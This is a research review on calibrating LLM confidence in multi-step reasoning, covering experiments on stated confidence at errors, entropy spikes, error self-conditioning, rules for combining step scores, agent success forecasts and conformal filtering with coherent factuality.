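Confidence hardly changed at the first error. Llama's changed the most, falling by ten points or more at 8.7 per cent of first errors, compared with 4.1 per cent of the matching points in error-free solutions. The judge sometimes misidentified where the first error occurred, but that doesn't explain the lack of change, because average confidence was almost the same one step earlier and one step later.

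The AUROC figures in the table use confidence that all steps so far are correct, and count every step from the first error onwards as wrong. With these labels, a score based only on the step number reached an AUROC of about 0.7. Stated confidence did worse, at 0.502 to 0.600. To remove the effect of position, Theron compared steps only with others at the same position, such as third steps with third steps, then averaged the results. This produced the range of 0.500 to 0.561, close to chance for every model.

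For confidence in a single step, the equivalent range was 0.500 to 0.552. This range is harder to interpret because, as Theron acknowledges, it is reasonable to have high confidence in a step that is wrong only because of an earlier mistake when the question is about that step alone. The failure is clearer at the first error, where the step itself is wrong and average confidence was still at least 95 per cent.

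The models also reported nearly the same confidence in the whole solution so far as in the latest step. At the first error, confidence in the whole solution was on average less than half a point lower. If the percentages had been consistent, confidence in the whole solution would have fallen as small doubts about the steps added up. After an error, it should have dropped and stayed low.

Theron also tested whether a model's confidence drops at an error and then recovers too quickly, which would hide the problem from anyone who checked the confidence later. Confidence recovered no faster after an error than after a drop in a correct solution. However, the four models produced only 117 usable drops, most of them from Llama and very few from the other three.

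### Inserting doubt

In the second half of the experiment, Theron supplied the confidence scores himself instead of measuring the model's, and observed what the model did next. He cut solutions off right after the first wrong step, added a pair of percentages in the usual format, and had the model continue eight times. Both percentages were 95 in one condition and 10 in another. He did the same after correct steps at matching depths. In a second version, the prompt also told the model to re-examine earlier steps whenever its confidence in the whole solution was below 50 per cent.

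| Continuations that ended in the right answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, marked 95% | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Wrong step, marked 10% | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
| Wrong step, marked 10%, told to re-examine | 38.0% | 32.5% | 9.4% | 38.5% |
| Correct step, marked 95% | 92.6% | 81.8% | 69.7% | 93.8% |
| Correct step, marked 10% | 89.1% | 68.8% | 62.1% | 75.7% |
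| Correct step, marked 10%, told to re-examine | 84.0% | 53.4% | 58.3% | 81.2% |

When the models continued from a wrong step with their original confidence percentages, only 3 to 21 per cent of attempts recovered. Compared with a mark of 95 per cent, a low percentage raised recovery by 3.7 to 22.5 points in all four models, even though it didn't show what was wrong. The instruction to re-examine raised recovery further, but recovery stayed below 40 per cent in every condition in the table.

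Doubt about correct steps did harm. The largest loss was Llama's: with the instruction to re-examine, a 10 per cent mark reduced its success from 76.2 to 53.4 per cent. Whether intervention pays therefore depends on how often the alarms are right. If $\Delta_{\text{err}}$ is the gain from doubting a wrong step and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ the loss from doubting a correct one, the smallest share of alarms that must be right is

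$$\pi^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{err}} + \Delta_{\text{clean}}}$$

For Llama without the extra instruction, the threshold is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56 per cent. Across models and prompts, it ranged from about 21 per cent for Phi-4 to 81 per cent for Mistral. Checking every step is harder than the formula implies, because the checker can raise a false alarm before the error occurs. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per step, the chance of reaching an error at step 6 without a false alarm is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent.

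The models expressed doubt about as often after correct steps as after wrong ones. Theron counted phrases such as "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate" in the continuations. With a 10 per cent mark and the instruction to re-examine, Llama used them in 92.3 per cent of continuations from wrong steps and 91.7 per cent of those from correct ones. Phi-4 used them in 83.5 per cent of each.

With a 95 per cent mark and the same instruction, though, Llama used such phrases in 49.1 per cent of continuations from wrong steps and Phi-4 in 17.0 per cent, while no model used them in more than 4.5 per cent of continuations from correct steps. An error therefore sometimes affects what these two models write next, even when the stated confidence is 95 per cent, so the percentage is a poor summary of whatever information a model has about its own working.

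It is still unclear why the percentages fail. Theron suggests that a model may tend to affirm what it has just written, may be unable to check the step, or may have information about the error that its stated percentage doesn't reflect. Having the model check its own unfinished solution in a separate session would help distinguish the first two explanations, and the 2023 snowballing results give some reason to expect it to do better there. Theron did not run that check, measure word probabilities, or test large models or models trained to reason at length. His results are therefore evidence against the percentages that small models write during a solution, but they don't test the other signals.

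### Entropy where reasoning goes wrong

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study word probabilities in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They took solutions to American competition problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length and split them into segments at the blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each segment was valid, and people checked the quality of the labels. For each segment, the researchers averaged the entropy of the model's predictions over all the words. Average entropy spiked where a valid segment gave way to an invalid one, and invalid segments had clearly higher entropy overall than valid ones (p < 0.001).

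The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Theron's flat line. Entropy comes from the probabilities of every candidate word, including those the model didn't choose, while a stated percentage is text the model writes afterwards. In the pencil example, the entropy at the product is 0.93 whatever confidence the model later states, and the two need not agree. The models and problems also differed, so the studies don't show whether entropy would have risen at the errors that Theron's models reported with 95 per cent confidence. Measuring both signals in the same solutions would answer this, and Theron notes that the software he used provides word probabilities without extra computation.

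The finding that entropy stays higher in later invalid segments seems harder to reconcile with the pencil example, where entropy fell back at once. The labels probably explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues call a segment valid if it is logically sound given the problem and the preceding segments. They found that over 85 per cent of failures began in the first 30 per cent of the text, and that the reasoning afterwards was long and coherent. Yet 43.5 per cent of the failed solutions contained exactly one invalid segment. If Gemini had marked every consequence of an error as invalid, most failed solutions would have contained many invalid segments. It is therefore likely that the later invalid segments are mostly new native errors, and that propagated errors are among the segments labelled valid, which have low entropy. The paper also defines an invalid segment as one that introduces an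 error preventing a correct final answer, which supports this explanation.

Entropy may thus help locate where a solution went wrong, but it is of little use for flagging the later lines that build on the mistake. Even for locating the mistake, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because a difference between averages doesn't show how many errors a threshold would catch or how many correct steps it would flag. Entropy also rises when a model can choose among several good phrasings or valid methods, and Claim Conditioned Probability was meant to separate that kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about whether a claim is correct.

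Zhu and colleagues built a working system on the signal. It measures the entropy at the first word of each new segment and intervenes if that is above the 90th percentile of the values so far. It then tries three short continuations, one starting with "Wait," and another with "Let me reconsider:", and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 51.3 to 59.8 per cent.

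But most of that gain depended on a separate rule that stops the model from reopening its reasoning when it is near its length limit. Without the rule, accuracy was 53.0 per cent, only 1.7 points above the unmodified model's. The system provides useful evidence that intervention can help, but only weakly supports the claim that entropy spikes identify errors.

A further experiment shows that many failures were not inevitable when they began. The model restarted each failed solution several times from the last valid segment before the error. In more than 20 per cent of failed solutions, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. As in the pencil example, the starting point matters, because resampling from before the error can reveal that the model had better options, while resampling from after it mostly reproduces the consequences.

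### New errors after old ones

An early mistake can carry into later steps, but it can also make a model more likely to make new mistakes. Amit and colleagues isolated this second effect with a task from their SALT benchmark, in which a model rewrites a long string of DNA letters by swapping A with T and C with G. Each output letter depends only on the input letter in the same position. An earlier mistake therefore doesn't change the correct answer for later letters, and any additional mistake is a native error.

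The researchers took a model's partial answer, replaced some correct letters with wrong ones or some wrong letters with correct ones, and had the model produce the next letter again. They compared each result with the letter the same model wrote at the same place after its original partial answer. This pairing matters because early and late errors would tend to occur together on a difficult string even if neither caused the other. The analysis covered 51,260 regenerated letters, including 4,910 that followed an unaltered partial answer.

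Damaging the prefix lowered the chance of a correct next letter by an average of 23 percentage points over the range of changes tested, and repairing it raised the chance by 12 points. Accuracy across the whole prefix mattered more than accuracy in the last ten letters. When both were included in the same analysis, a prefix that was 10 percentage points more accurate was associated with a 3.7-point higher chance of a correct next letter, compared with 1.9 points for the same improvement in the last ten letters.

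One plausible reason that independent letters interfere with one another is that the model uses what it has already written to keep its place in the input, and loses its place when those letters no longer match. It may also continue the pattern of an unreliable answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Amit and colleagues also caution that the size of the effect could differ in ordinary use, because they changed letters at random positions, while natural errors may cluster or take particular forms.

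The evidence for an effect of length is weaker because the researchers did not manipulate length. They estimated how accuracy changed with the number of letters already written while holding the accuracy of the prefix fixed. After an entirely correct prefix, the estimated chance of a correct next letter fell from 0.92 at the start to about 0.23 at the longest lengths. After an entirely wrong prefix, it fell from 0.25 to about 0.02. The average fall was 0.43, and 95 per cent of it had occurred by about the 67th letter. Without the adjustment for earlier errors, the fall was 0.50, which would overstate the effect of length.

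Amit and colleagues describe length as a limited background burden and the correctness of the prefix as the stronger influence on what follows. In their results, the effect of length is limited only in that the decline levels off. The fall of 0.43 is large, about the same size as the estimated effect of changing the prefix from completely wrong to completely right. Any explanation of why long answers deteriorate should include both influences, although only the effect of earlier errors has experimental support here.

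The DNA experiment measured correctness, not confidence, so it can't show whether confidence was lower for the new errors. It does add a reason to distrust scores that treat each claim separately, because a mistake could make later steps less reliable even when they don't depend on it, as with the four sound steps in the omelette recipe.

### Whether reasoning models escape

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar effect over long tasks. They gave models the knowledge and plan each task needed, so the models only had to carry out the plan. Models became more likely to make mistakes when the context contained their own errors from earlier turns. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Context length did not fully explain it, and larger models were no less susceptible.

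"Thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, did help, but how completely is less certain. In an online thread, Kellogg (2025) reproduced a passage from the first version of the paper stating that recent thinking models "are not affected by prior mistakes". The abstract now makes the weaker claim that thinking mitigates the effect. According to the same passage, DeepSeek-V3 could not carry out even two steps in a single turn without writing out its reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed 200 and GPT-5 more than 1,000. Those counts depend on how often a model makes errors as well as on how well it performs after one.

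Amit and colleagues came to a less favourable view, finding that both reasoning models and ordinary ones were much less accurate after earlier mistakes. But they used the answers as the models wrote them, without altering prefixes, and ignored the reasoning before the final answer. If that reasoning contained a bad draft, both early and late errors in the answer could have come from the draft, rather than one causing the other. The result is therefore compatible with a real reduction in self-conditioning.

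For mathematics, the most relevant evidence again comes from Zhu and colleagues, whose small reasoning model regularly continued from an early error with long, coherent and wrong working. Training a model to reason gives it more opportunities to go back, but doesn't guarantee that it will. When it doesn't, its solution can look as confident as a correct one.

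## Why step scores do not combine into a score for the whole chain

Even if every step in a solution had a perfectly calibrated confidence score, a reader would still need a way to combine the scores into one for the whole solution. Researchers usually use a simple formula, such as a product or an average. Each formula is right only if errors in different steps are related in a particular way, and the step scores don't show how the errors are related.

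### Product, minimum, mean and last step

Suppose solution A has four steps with scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.95, and solution B has ten steps that all score 0.92.

| Rule | A | B | When the result makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.51 | 0.43 | Steps succeed or fail independently, or each score already assumes that the earlier steps are right |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.92 | The other steps fail only when the weakest one does |
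| Mean | 0.86 | 0.92 | The reader wants the expected share of correct steps |
| Geometric mean | 0.85 | 0.92 | As for the product, but the reader wants a typical step and not the whole chain |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.92 | The last score already reflects everything before it |

The product and the last step favour A, while the other three favour B.

Most tests of these rules use process reward models, the trained step checkers described earlier, to pick the best of several solutions, and the results conflict. The minimum clearly beat both kinds of mean at assessing validity in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024). The mean did slightly better than the minimum in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), but the researchers adopted the minimum anyway because a single error invalidates a proof. The last step beat both the minimum and the product in *Scaling LLM Test-Time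 Compute Optimally* (2024).

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, taking the product or minimum of the scores is reasonable. But some checkers, such as Math-Shepherd, learn to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from the current point. Multiplying those estimates counts the same risk again at every step, so the last estimate is a better summary. In the paper's tests, the last score did much better than the product and minimum for checkers trained this way, but worse for checkers trained on human or model judgements of each step.

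Multiplying step scores also penalises longer solutions, because each additional score below 1 lowers the product. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured one consequence by deleting a step from one of 32 solutions to a problem, rescoring that solution and checking whether the top-ranked solution changed. Across seven checkers and two sets of mathematics problems, the top-ranked solution changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points.

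Those changes do not necessarily affect accuracy. With one checker, the product and the geometric mean picked different solutions for 216 of 500 competition problems, but the product's choices were right 372 times and the geometric mean's 369 times. Different rules can therefore choose solutions about equally well, but deciding whether to trust a particular solution requires a probability.

### The exact rule

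Let $Y_t$ be 1 if step $t$ is correct and 0 if it is not. The probability $R$ that all $T$ steps are correct is

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(Y_t = 1 \mid Y_1 = \dots = Y_{t-1} = 1)$$

The chance that every step in a chain is correct is a product with one factor per step, where each factor is the chance that the step is correct given that all the earlier ones were. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however the steps are related. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to questions where each fact is needed to look up the next. If every factor is 0.95, the chance that ten steps are all correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

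A calibrated step score may not supply those factors, because calibration links it to $p_t = P(Y_t = 1)$, the step's separate probability. This probability averages over all attempts, including those that have already gone wrong. The product of the separate probabilities equals $R$ if the steps are independent, but otherwise it can be too high or too low.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use a single toss of a fair coin to show that calibrated step scores don't determine the chance that a whole chain succeeds. In one version of their two-step example, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. In another, the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails. Each step succeeds half the time in both versions, so a score of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated for each step. Multiplying the scores gives 1/4, but the chance that both steps succeed is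 1/2 in the first version and 0 in the second.

The possible error is larger in a longer chain. If ten steps each have a separate probability of 0.95, the product is again about 0.60, but the true probability that all ten are correct can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. It is 0.95 if all ten steps fail in the same 5 per cent of attempts, and 0.50 if no two steps ever fail in the same attempt, because the failures then add up to half of all attempts.

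Differences in difficulty between problems are enough to push the true value towards the top of that range, even if no error causes another. Suppose a model gets every step right on 90 per cent of problems, and on the rest has an independent 50 per cent chance of getting each step right. Each step is correct 95 per cent of the time overall, but the chance that all ten are correct is just over 0.90. Multiplying the ten step probabilities gives 0.60, which greatly understates the model's reliability.

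The definition of a correct step matters too. Under the stricter labels described earlier, a step that depends on a mistake is also wrong. If each step relies on the one before, the probability that the last step is correct is also the probability that the whole chain is correct. With a 5 per cent chance of a new error at each step, the probability that a step is correct falls from 0.95 at step 1 to 0.60 at step 10. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.06, a tenth of the true figure for the chain.

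The models in Theron's experiment gave almost the same score for their confidence in all the steps so far (the cumulative score) as for their confidence in the latest step. These scores would be consistent only if errors in different steps nearly always occurred together. If each step score instead assumes that the earlier steps are right, the product of the step scores should equal the cumulative score. But Theron found that, at the first error, Qwen's cumulative score was on average 9.2 points above the product, and the other three models' scores were 0.6 to 1.7 points above it.

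### A bound on the error

Lin and colleagues also derive a formula for the gap between the true probability and the product of separate probabilities. Write $q_k$ for the probability that step $k$ is correct given that all earlier steps were. Then

$$R - \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t = \sum_{k=2}^{T}\Bigl(\prod_{t<k} q_t\Bigr)(q_k - p_k)\Bigl(\prod_{t>k} p_t\Bigr)$$

The sum comes from turning the product into the exact rule one factor at a time: replace $p_2$ with $q_2$, then $p_3$ with $q_3$, and add up the changes. The other factors are all at most 1, so the total error can't exceed the sum of the differences $|q_k - p_k|$. Each difference depends on how strongly the step is linked to what came before:

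$$q_k - p_k = \rho_k\,\sqrt{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)(1-R_{k-1})}{R_{k-1}}}$$

Here $R_{k-1}$ is the probability that all the steps before $k$ are correct, and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between that event and step $k$ being correct. In the first coin example, the correlation is 1, so $q_2 - p_2$ is 1/2. The gap is half of that, or 1/4, which equals the true value (1/2) minus the product (1/4).

Even weak correlation matters over ten steps. If every step has a separate probability of 0.95 and every correlation is 0.1, the formula gives a true probability of 0.66, compared with 0.60 for the product. The bound allows an error of up to 0.095. The bound soon becomes useless for longer chains, because the ratio of $1-R_{k-1}$ to $R_{k-1}$ grows as an error-free start becomes less likely. Lin and colleagues calculate that for 20 steps at about 0.9 each, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible difference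 between two probabilities, once the correlations reach roughly 0.13.

The bound also covers only one source of error. Another is that the confidence a model reports, which developers multiply, may be wrong. To separate the two sources, Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer 150 chains of four unrelated grade-school mathematics problems, with each chain in a single context. The model got all four right in 42 per cent of chains. The product of its actual accuracies on the four positions was 0.37, only 0.05 too low, but the product of its stated confidence averaged 0.84. Overconfidence on single problems was the much larger source of error in this test, though one mistake is unlikely to cause another when the problems are unrelated.

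### Forecasts during long tasks

Lin and colleagues found stronger links between steps in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by seeing the result of each action before choosing the next. Their main long test was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. A built-in expert planner calculates how many actions remain, and the researchers counted a step as correct if it didn't increase that number. For Qwen3.5-9B, the chance that the first 20 steps were all correct was 0.62, compared with 0.49 for the product of the separate step probabilities. At 50 steps, the figures were 0.27 and 0.14. Both gaps were within the bound, but the bound had grown to 0.76 by 50 steps.

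Part of the link comes from differences in difficulty between games, so the researchers also compared repeated attempts at the same game. The correlation was then only 0.035 (95 per cent interval 0.002 to 0.067) under the lenient definition of a correct step, but 0.395 when a step counted as correct only if it made progress. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same contrast, and its correlation under the lenient definition could have been zero. The size of the correlation therefore depends heavily on how a correct step is defined.

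The researchers also asked the agents at every step for the probability that they would eventually succeed. This method avoids multiplying step scores and needs no step labels, because the researchers could check every forecast against the final outcome. They pooled the forecasts from all steps and computed their ECE, calling the result trajectory-checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE). Besides ALFWorld, they used 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several articles, and limited the agents to six steps per question.

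| | Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 300 | 300 | 512 | 416 |
| Average number of steps | 3.2 | 2.7 | 33.5 | 38.3 |
| Success rate | 65.7% | 71.7% | 51.4% | 31.7% |
| TC-ECE of stated forecasts | 0.125 | 0.248 | 0.209 | 0.650 |
| Early forecasts minus actual success | −9.6 points | +24.5 points | −11.7 points | +30.1 points |
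| Late forecasts minus actual success | +28.6 points | +60.8 points | +42.0 points | +83.2 points |

All four agents were overconfident late in their attempts, which is when a warning would be most useful to someone deciding whether to stop them. Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts, but the pattern is clear in the long ALFWorld runs.

A pooled score can hide errors that differ between steps. At step 1, Qwen2.5-32B's average forecast was a 49 per cent chance of success, and 66 per cent of attempts succeeded. At step 6, the average forecast was 45 per cent, and only 13 per cent succeeded. The pooled TC-ECE of 0.125 combines these opposite errors. When Lin and colleagues adjusted the forecasts to match observed success rates, using one adjustment for all steps, TC-ECE fell to 0.028. Forecasts at steps 4 to 6 were still 26 to 41 percentage points too high, but they had little influence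 on the average because they made up only 99 of the 954 forecasts.

Attempts still running at late steps are a different group from those running at early steps, because many of the successful attempts have already finished. The step number alone can therefore help predict success. Lin and colleagues compared the agents' forecasts with a baseline that uses nothing else. On ALFWorld, the baseline's AUROC was 0.755 for Qwen's attempts and 0.768 for Llama's. The agents' own forecasts scored 0.533 and 0.293, so Llama tended to be more confident in attempts that failed. The baseline was also far better calibrated, with a TC-ECE of 0.021 for Qwen's attempts and 0.009 for Llama's.

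The result was different on HotpotQA, where most attempts took about three steps, so the step number was less informative. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.591, compared with 0.562 for the baseline, but the difference was too small to show that they were better. Gemini's forecasts ranked attempts better than the baseline, whose AUROC was 0.495, but were much worse calibrated. A forecast can therefore contain information that the step number lacks and still estimate the chance of success poorly.

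Multiplying the stated step scores produced an AUROC of 0.732 for Qwen on ALFWorld, close to the baseline. The product can only stay level or fall as steps are added, so it partly measures how long an attempt has lasted. The step scores were too low throughout, by 22 points early and 31 points late, while the same agent's late forecasts of success were 42 points too high. Correcting one kind of score would therefore not correct the other. This evidence comes from one simulated environment and two fairly small models, so the errors could be larger or smaller in mathematics or in the strongest current agents.

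### When an error does not spoil the answer

The exact rule gives the probability that every step is correct. The probability of a right answer can be higher, because a model may correct an error or make one that doesn't affect the result. If flawless solutions always give the right answer, and a share $r$ of flawed ones do too, then

$$P(\text{right answer}) = R + (1-R)\,r$$

In Theron's data, 231 of the 2,017 solutions with an error (11.5 per cent) still reached the right answer. The share was 17 per cent for Llama and between 7 and 10 per cent for the other three models. Another 1,821 solutions had no error, so 47 per cent of all solutions were free of errors, but 53 per cent had the right answer. Even a perfect estimate of $R$ would have understated the chance of a right answer by six percentage points. Each model solved these problems only some of the time, so the gap could be different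 on easier or harder ones.

The count of 231 is probably too high. The judge that located the errors wrongly flagged 3 of 100 flawless solutions in its validation test. At that rate, it would have flagged about 56 flawless solutions in the main data, all counted in the 231. It also missed errors in 32 solutions with wrong answers, and Theron excluded those solutions.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 solutions that reached the right answer but contained an error in the reasoning. In eight, the model made the error in an exploratory attempt or fixed it before concluding. Seven had errors in supplementary claims, and seven had numerical or algebraic mistakes too small to change the conclusion. Only the remaining two lacked a valid argument for their answer. Most of these errors would therefore matter to someone marking every line, but not to someone who needs only the result.

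A model may also recover from an error without correcting it in the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when researchers inserted errors into the reasoning of R1 models on grade-school problems, the models gave the right answer without correcting the error in their reasoning in 55 to 78 per cent of cases. This may be weak evidence about errors that models make themselves, since a model can probably redo a sum that it would normally get right. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search for silent corrections of models' own mistakes, which found them only where the model had probably seen the problem in training.

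Undoing an error doesn't guarantee success either. In about 60 per cent of the ALFWorld attempts that contained an error, the expert's remaining plan later became as short as it had been before the first error. But only 10 per cent of these attempts by Qwen and 8 per cent of those by Llama succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used up in undoing the errors. That can't be the whole explanation, because attempts with an early first error almost never succeeded, although they had the most steps left. Hard games probably cause both early errors and failure.

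To allow for recovery, Lin and colleagues consider counting a step as correct whenever success is still possible after it. The exact rule then gives the chance of final success, but nobody can observe those labels while the model is working, and estimating them is as hard as the original problem.

The alternative is to learn the chance of success from completed attempts. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) fits one confidence score to a whole attempt, using word probabilities within steps and how they change between steps. The method is trained on the final outcome, which already reflects any links between steps and any recovery from earlier errors. Lin and colleagues tried a much simpler version on their four-question chains, fitting a logistic regression to five summaries of the stated confidence scores, including their mean, minimum and product. ECE for the whole chain was 0.36 to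 0.53 with the plain product and 0.04 to 0.18 with the regression.

This approach needs labelled attempts at similar tasks, though not necessarily many. On HotpotQA, scores fitted to 25 labelled attempts were better calibrated than Qwen's original forecasts in about three quarters of resampled tests, and scores fitted to 200 were better calibrated in almost all of them. Adding labels did not improve how well the fitted scores separated successful attempts from failed ones.

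## Filtering claims together with what they depend on

A system can delete the doubtful claims from a chain of reasoning and show only the rest, instead of estimating the chance that the whole chain is right. Conformal prediction can provide a guarantee for the claims that remain. But if the system scores each claim separately, it may delete a premise and keep the conclusion that depends on it.

### Conformal filtering of separate claims

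Mohri and Hashimoto introduced this kind of filtering for language models in 2024. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and extends it to reasoning. Developers collect questions like those the system will face, have the model answer them, split the answers into claims, and have people mark each claim true or false. Each claim also gets a confidence score, here based on how often newly sampled answers support it.

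For each labelled answer $i$, the developers find $r_i$, the lowest threshold at which all the claims that pass are true. If the highest-scoring false claim has a confidence of 0.6, the threshold must be just above 0.6. With $n$ labelled answers and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, they sort these values from lowest to highest and use the one in position $k$:

$$\hat q_\alpha = r_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

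With 50 labelled answers and a permitted error rate of 10 per cent, $k$ is 45.9 rounded up, or 46. The 46th lowest value is high enough for at least 46 of the 50 labelled answers. The system then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below it, with this guarantee:

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{every kept claim is true}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The guarantee requires the labelled and new examples to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. The new answer's safe threshold is then equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 51 answers, so it has a 46/51 chance, or 90.2 per cent, of being among the lowest 46. The upper limit also assumes that no two answers tie, which developers can ensure by adding a little random noise.

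The guarantee applies to whole filtered answers, so at a 10 per cent error rate about nine in ten answers contain no false claims. It holds on average over questions and over possible sets of labelled examples, so a filter can satisfy it while failing often on geometry and almost never on arithmetic. The guarantee does not cover new kinds of questions.

The guarantee also doesn't require a filtered answer to be useful. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. With 50 labelled answers, any permitted error rate below 1/51, about 2 per cent, would require a 51st value when there are only 50, so the system would have to delete every claim.

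### A conclusion without its premise

Mohri and Hashimoto treat an answer as factual if each of its claims is true. Rubin-Toles and colleagues call this independent factuality and use a problem about a straight line to show why it is too weak for reasoning. The line passes through (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q), and the task is to find p + q. The model's solution has eight steps:

| Step | Statement | True? |
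|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slope is −3/2, from the second and third points | Yes |
| 2 | The slope is also −9/(p − 2), from the first and second points | Yes |
| 3 | Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2) | Yes |
| 4 | Solving the equation gives p = 8 | Yes |
| 5 | The slope is also (q + 5)/11 | Yes |
| 6 | Setting this equal to −3/2 gives −3/2 = (q + 5)/11 | Yes |
| 7 | Solving this gives q = −16.5 | No |
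| 8 | Therefore p + q = −8.5 | No |

In step 7, the model multiplied −3/2 by 11 but did not subtract 5. The correct value of q is −21.5, and the answer is −13.5. With a permitted error rate of 10 per cent, the independent filter removed both wrong steps. But it also removed step 2 and kept step 3, which sets "these" equal although the reader has seen only one of the two slopes. The output still counts as factual because every remaining claim is true.

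In another problem, about an investment, the same filter deleted the formula for compound interest and kept three lines that begin "In the formula". Scoring by support frequency can easily leave such gaps, because another solution may reach the same equation without writing out the line before it.

### Coherent factuality

Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, coherent factuality, which applies to claims in a particular order. If $X$ is the question and $C_{\text{true}}$ is a body of accepted facts, the claims $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are coherently factual if

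$$\text{for every } i,\; y_i \text{ is deducible from } (y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),\; X \text{ and } C_{\text{true}}$$

Like Mukherjee and colleagues' definition of a sound step, this rules out both native and propagated errors. It also requires the filtered answer to include the premises, but it doesn't require relevance, so a list of true, well-supported remarks that never answers the question would pass.

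Which facts count as accepted depends on the problem. A solution can usually assume that √2 is irrational, but not if the task is to prove it. The researchers leave "deducible" undefined because a step that is obvious to a professional mathematician may not be to a schoolchild.

To apply the standard, the filter needs a deducibility graph, in which arrows run from each claim to the claims that rely on it. A claim's ancestors are all the claims that lead to it through one or more arrows. An ideal graph would have an extra point for the question and the accepted facts, and every correct, supported claim would trace back to that point. With such a graph, one could keep those claims without scoring any.

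In practice, the filter uses an approximate graph, which shows what each claim relies on but not which claims are right. A missing arrow is worse than an unnecessary one, because the filter may then keep a claim without its premise, while an unnecessary arrow only makes a claim harder to keep. In the main experiments, GPT-4o drew the graphs after being given two worked examples and an instruction to record what a claim relies on even if the claim is wrong.

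### The filter on a small graph

Suppose the shop from the earlier example sells its bags of ten pencils at 20p a pencil, and the question is how much money the bags bring in. A model's answer contains five claims. Each claim's risk is 1 minus the fraction of five sampled answers that support it.

| Claim | Relies directly on | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A. 17 × 24 = 408 pencils | The question | 0.2 |
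| B. 408 − 58 = 350 pencils remain | A | 0.6 |
| C. 350 ÷ 10 = 35 bags | B | 0.2 |
| D. A bag sells for 10 × 20p = £2 | The question | 0 |
| E. 35 bags bring in £75 | C and D | 0.8 |

Claim E is wrong because 35 bags at £2 bring in £70. The filter tries each risk score as a limit, keeps the claims at or below it, and then removes any that depend, directly or indirectly, on a claim above the limit.

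| Risk limit | Claims within the limit | Claims left after the ancestor check | Coherently factual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | D | Yes |
| 0.2 | A, C, D | A, D | Yes |
| 0.6 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | Yes |
| 0.8 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E | No |

An answer with five claims can therefore produce at most six candidates, including the empty one. The answer's tolerance, $r$, is the risk limit at which a candidate first fails, here 0.8.

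Calibration repeats this for every labelled answer. The quantile formula is unchanged but now applies to the values $1 - r_i$, and the cut-off for new answers is $1 - \hat q_\alpha$. With nine labelled answers and a permitted error rate of 20 per cent, $k$ is 8. The eighth lowest value of $1 - r_i$ belongs to the answer with the second lowest tolerance $r_i$, so if the two lowest tolerances are 0.2 and 0.4, the cut-off is 0.4.

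If the pencil answer is new, the system outputs the candidate with the highest limit below 0.4, which contains A and D. Filtering the claims separately at the same cut-off would also keep C, which divides 350 pencils into bags although no remaining line gives that number. Requiring coherence therefore removes C, a true claim, because few sampled answers supported its premise. A cut-off of 0.7 would keep A to D, and a cut-off above 0.8 would keep the wrong total.

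A simpler approach is to calibrate the separate-claim filter first and then remove any claims with missing ancestors. The result is coherent if the graph is good, but the second step removes errors that the calibration didn't account for. In tests by Rubin-Toles and colleagues, this approach often exceeded the requested level of factuality and removed more claims than necessary.

### Which half of the guarantee needs a good graph

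The new guarantee puts the same bounds on the probability that the kept claims are "coherently factual" as the old one put on the probability that they are all true. The lower bound, $1-\alpha$, requires only exchangeability. A poor graph produces poor candidates, but annotators mark these as failures in the labelled answers, which makes the cut-off stricter.

The upper half limits how cautious the filter can be, and it does need a good graph for every answer. Its proof assumes that once a candidate has failed, adding more claims can't make it coherently factual again. It also assumes that every answer contains an error.

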